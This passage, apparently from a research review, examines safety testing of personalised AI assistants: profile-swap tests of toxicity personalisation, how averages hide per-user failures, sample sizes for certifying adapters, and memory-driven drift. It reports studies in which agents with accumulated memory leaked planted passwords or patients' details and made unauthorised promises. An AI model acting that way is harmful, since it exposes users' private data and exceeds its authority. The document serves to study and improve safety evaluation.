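where $T_c(p)$ is an automatic toxicity score for answer $p$, and $d_{u,p}$ is how much the user disliked it, from 0 to 1. Suppose someone strongly disliked an answer with an insult score of 0.6 ($d = 0.8$) and hardly disliked one with a score of 0.1 ($d = 0.1$). The profile value for insults is (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.54. A high value suggests that the user is sensitive to insults, although it also rises if the user simply saw more of them.

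Slanina compared four scoring methods, two of them language-model judges and two mathematical formulas. A small Llama model wrote eight candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, and each method picked the answer that best fitted the profile of the prompt's writer. Slanina ran this experiment four times. The error was the average difference between the toxicity scores of the chosen answer and those of the answer the person had preferred in PRISM. A single ordinary answer had an error of 0.0198, and all four methods reduced this by 23 to 28%.

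Slanina tested this apparently successful personalisation by choosing again from the same candidates using other people's profiles. The table shows the results for one of the formulas.

| Profile used to choose the answer | Average error | Boundary violations |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.01432 | 41.2% |
| Other users', assigned at random | 0.01440 | 44.5% |
| The average of all users | 0.01353 | 42.8% |

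Strangers' profiles reduced the average error almost as much as the user's own, and the average profile reduced it more. Most people preferred mild answers, so choosing milder answers for everyone was enough to lower the error. The 23 to 28% reduction is therefore not evidence that the system adapted to individuals.

The boundary-violation rate did show an effect of the profile. It counts how often the chosen answer is more toxic than the one the user preferred, and covers only the kinds of toxicity to which that user is more sensitive than most. If the profile made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. The effect did not show in the average error because that measure also penalises answers that are too mild, and mixes the user's sensitive areas with the others. Giving the sensitive areas more weight in the average did not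 reveal the effect, so counting violations instead of averaging errors seems to have mattered.

The effect on boundary violations was clear for only one of the four methods, a formula. It was uncertain for the other formula and absent for the language-model judges. Slanina appears to have tried this measure after finding no effect on the average error, so the result needs confirmation on new data. But another test supports it. With all four methods, toxicity fell most in the areas where the user was sensitive, and this pattern was much weaker with a stranger's profile.

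The thesis concerns personal limits, so its results should depend on the user's profile. When testing the common rules, swapping profiles should change nothing. An unchanged average would be weak evidence that the rules hold for every user, because in Delft the average stayed almost the same while individual results changed.

### Why a good average can hide unsafe assistants

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users. For 990 of them it answers 1% of harmful requests harmfully, and for the other ten it answers 30%. The average is

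$$\frac{990 \times 1\% + 10 \times 30\%}{1000} = 1.29\%.$$

A provider that accepts an average of up to 1.5% would approve this assistant, even though it has almost stopped protecting ten people. Those ten may be the users whom a failure would harm most, like the bereaved user in PS-Bench.

If a problem affects 1% of users, testing a few users would probably miss it. A random sample of ten has only about a 10% chance of including an affected user, and a sample of 100 misses all of them 35% of the time. Guo and colleagues used ten invented people in PS-Bench, which is too few to find a problem this rare.

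A provider should therefore report both the average failure rate and the number of users whose assistants exceed a limit. Some assistants will look bad by chance alone. If all 1,000 users' assistants had a true failure rate of 1% and the tester sent 100 requests to each, about 18 would fail four or more times. Most of those 18 would fail fewer than four times if tested again with new requests. An assistant with a true rate of 30% would fail about 30 times in each test.

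### The cost of certainty

Finding no failures doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

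If a million users have separate adapters, each adapter needs its own test. With 300 requests per adapter, the provider would have to generate and judge 300 million answers. If every adapter had a true failure rate of 1%, about 49,000 would still pass without a failure. To be 95% confident that no adapter with a failure rate of 1% or more had passed, the provider would need about 1,670 requests per adapter, or 1.7 billion answers in total.

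The test would also reject many good adapters, because one that fails on 0.1% of requests has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. If the automatic judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, even a perfect assistant would show about three failures in 300 requests, and the provider would have to review three million false alarms across all adapters.

Testing a random sample of adapters takes less work, but unsafe adapters may be outside the sample. If 300 randomly chosen adapters all proved safe, up to about 1% of the rest could still be unsafe, which would affect about 10,000 of the million users. If only ten of the million adapters were unsafe, the provider would have to test about 260,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

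These figures assume that the trials are independent. Testing 300 rewordings of one question about poison gives little evidence about how an assistant handles questions about weapons or self-harm. The 800 results per method in Slanina's thesis came from only 200 prompts, so Slanina also analysed one average per prompt, and the reductions in error remained statistically significant.

A provider can save effort by testing risky users more heavily. It could use Wang and colleagues' score for training examples to identify adapters trained on data that tend to weaken refusals, and it could search for memories related to self-harm or violence. The provider should still test some users at random, because a screening method will miss risks that its designers didn't foresee. Exact checks outside the adapted part take much less work to verify. If the same program blocks every payment above a fixed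 limit, the provider can test that program once for everyone, as long as no payment can bypass it.

### Synthetic personas and real histories

Researchers can create any number of synthetic personas, including rare combinations such as a depressed pharmacist with large debts, and publish them without exposing any real person. But synthetic histories, including the partly synthetic ones in PS-Bench, may lack the errors found in real data. In *MEM-STRESS*, a ring that supplied the chatbot with body data recorded some runs as swimming, and one participant said the chatbot had described a good night's sleep as bad.

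Real histories are slow to collect. Jain and colleagues needed two weeks to gather them from 38 people. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes another two-week study, in which a browser extension recorded participants' chatbot conversations with their consent. People with the most sensitive histories may be the least willing to take part, yet their assistants may most need testing. A sensible compromise is to test widely with synthetic personas and use a smaller group of volunteers to check whether the results hold for real users.

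Privacy law limits what a provider can do with everyone else's data. Slanina argues that even a toxicity profile used in a product would need the protection European law gives special categories of data, because it could identify someone or reveal sensitive traits. Users would have to be able to inspect and delete it. Swapping profiles is especially risky for privacy, since an answer written with Ruth's medical history might reveal her details to whoever reviews the test.

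A provider could instead run the test inside each user's account, delete the answers once an automatic judge has scored them, and keep only the number of failures. But then nobody could check the judge's decisions. The number could also reveal private information, because many failures on requests about self-harm might suggest that the user's memories concern that subject.

### Combined methods and slow drift

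In their 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues find three shortcomings in current research on the safety of personalised models. This research treats safety as the same for every user, studies each method of personalisation separately and can't capture risks that emerge over long use.

Testers should apply the same standard to every user when testing the common rules, as long as they report results for individual users. Dangers that depend on the user need separate test cases. *SAFETY SENTRY* includes pairs of cases that differ only in what the assistant remembers about the user, and adding that memory changes the correct decision. A complete test would combine such pairs with requests that the assistant should refuse whatever it remembers.

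Testing each personalization method separately can miss failures that occur only when methods are combined. For example, a stored memory that the user cooks on Sundays might make a question about poisoning look innocent, while an adapter makes the model less likely to add warnings. Each might be harmless alone. If memory, an adapter and a personal reward model can each be on or off, there are eight combinations, and testers should at least test the one that users have.

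Long-term use is harder to study because a user's requests change along with the assistant's memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an email assistant that processed 1,867 Enron emails written as the energy company approached collapse. The running total of unsafe answers rose both with and without memory, so part of the rise came from the emails, which had become more sensitive.

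One study isolated the effect of memory by replaying a history up to a certain point, freezing the memory and testing the assistant on 40 fixed requests. It repeated the test after every 200 interactions and compared each result with that of an assistant without memory. The requests were ordinary office tasks, and the failures included leaking one patient's details to another and making promises without authority. With memory systems that searched widely through old material, the share of failures caused by memory reached about 30 to 50% in two synthetic offices. It stayed at roughly 10 to 20% with a system that favoured recent messages.

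The researchers chose requests that were likely to cause failures, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend. The automatic judge also overcounted failures, since a human annotator confirmed only 81 of the 161 it attributed to memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors can't explain the trend because they don't depend on the length of the history. But they may depend on it, because some false alarms occurred when the judge mistook a person's own data for somebody else's, and a longer history offers more opportunities for that mistake.

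Their experiment with OpenClaw and a similar platform avoids this doubt because it needed no judge. They planted unique fake passwords in the agent's files and searched its output for them. Adding up to 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of routine, unrelated work to memory increased leaks in all seven combinations of model and platform. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The rates are rough because there were only 20 tasks, so GPT-5.4's 10% on OpenClaw represents two tasks.

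This is good evidence that harmless memories can weaken a rule as they accumulate, but the researchers simulated long use by replaying text. Real conversations can also go wrong partway through. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of an assistant for older adults, found drift in 160 of 449 sessions. In three types of session, the drift peaked 70 to 80% of the way through, so a test of single questions would have missed it.

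A provider can easily miss slow drift if it compares each month's results only with the previous month's. Suppose the harmful-answer rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. A test with 300 requests would produce about three failures at the start and 3.6 a month later, a difference nobody would notice. After a year the rate would be 3.4%, with about ten failures, so the provider should also compare each result with the original baseline. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), a paper on driving assistants, recommends keeping traceable records of memory revisions and software versions. Without them, a provider that replaced the base model and the memory system in the same month would struggle to find out which change had weakened the rules.
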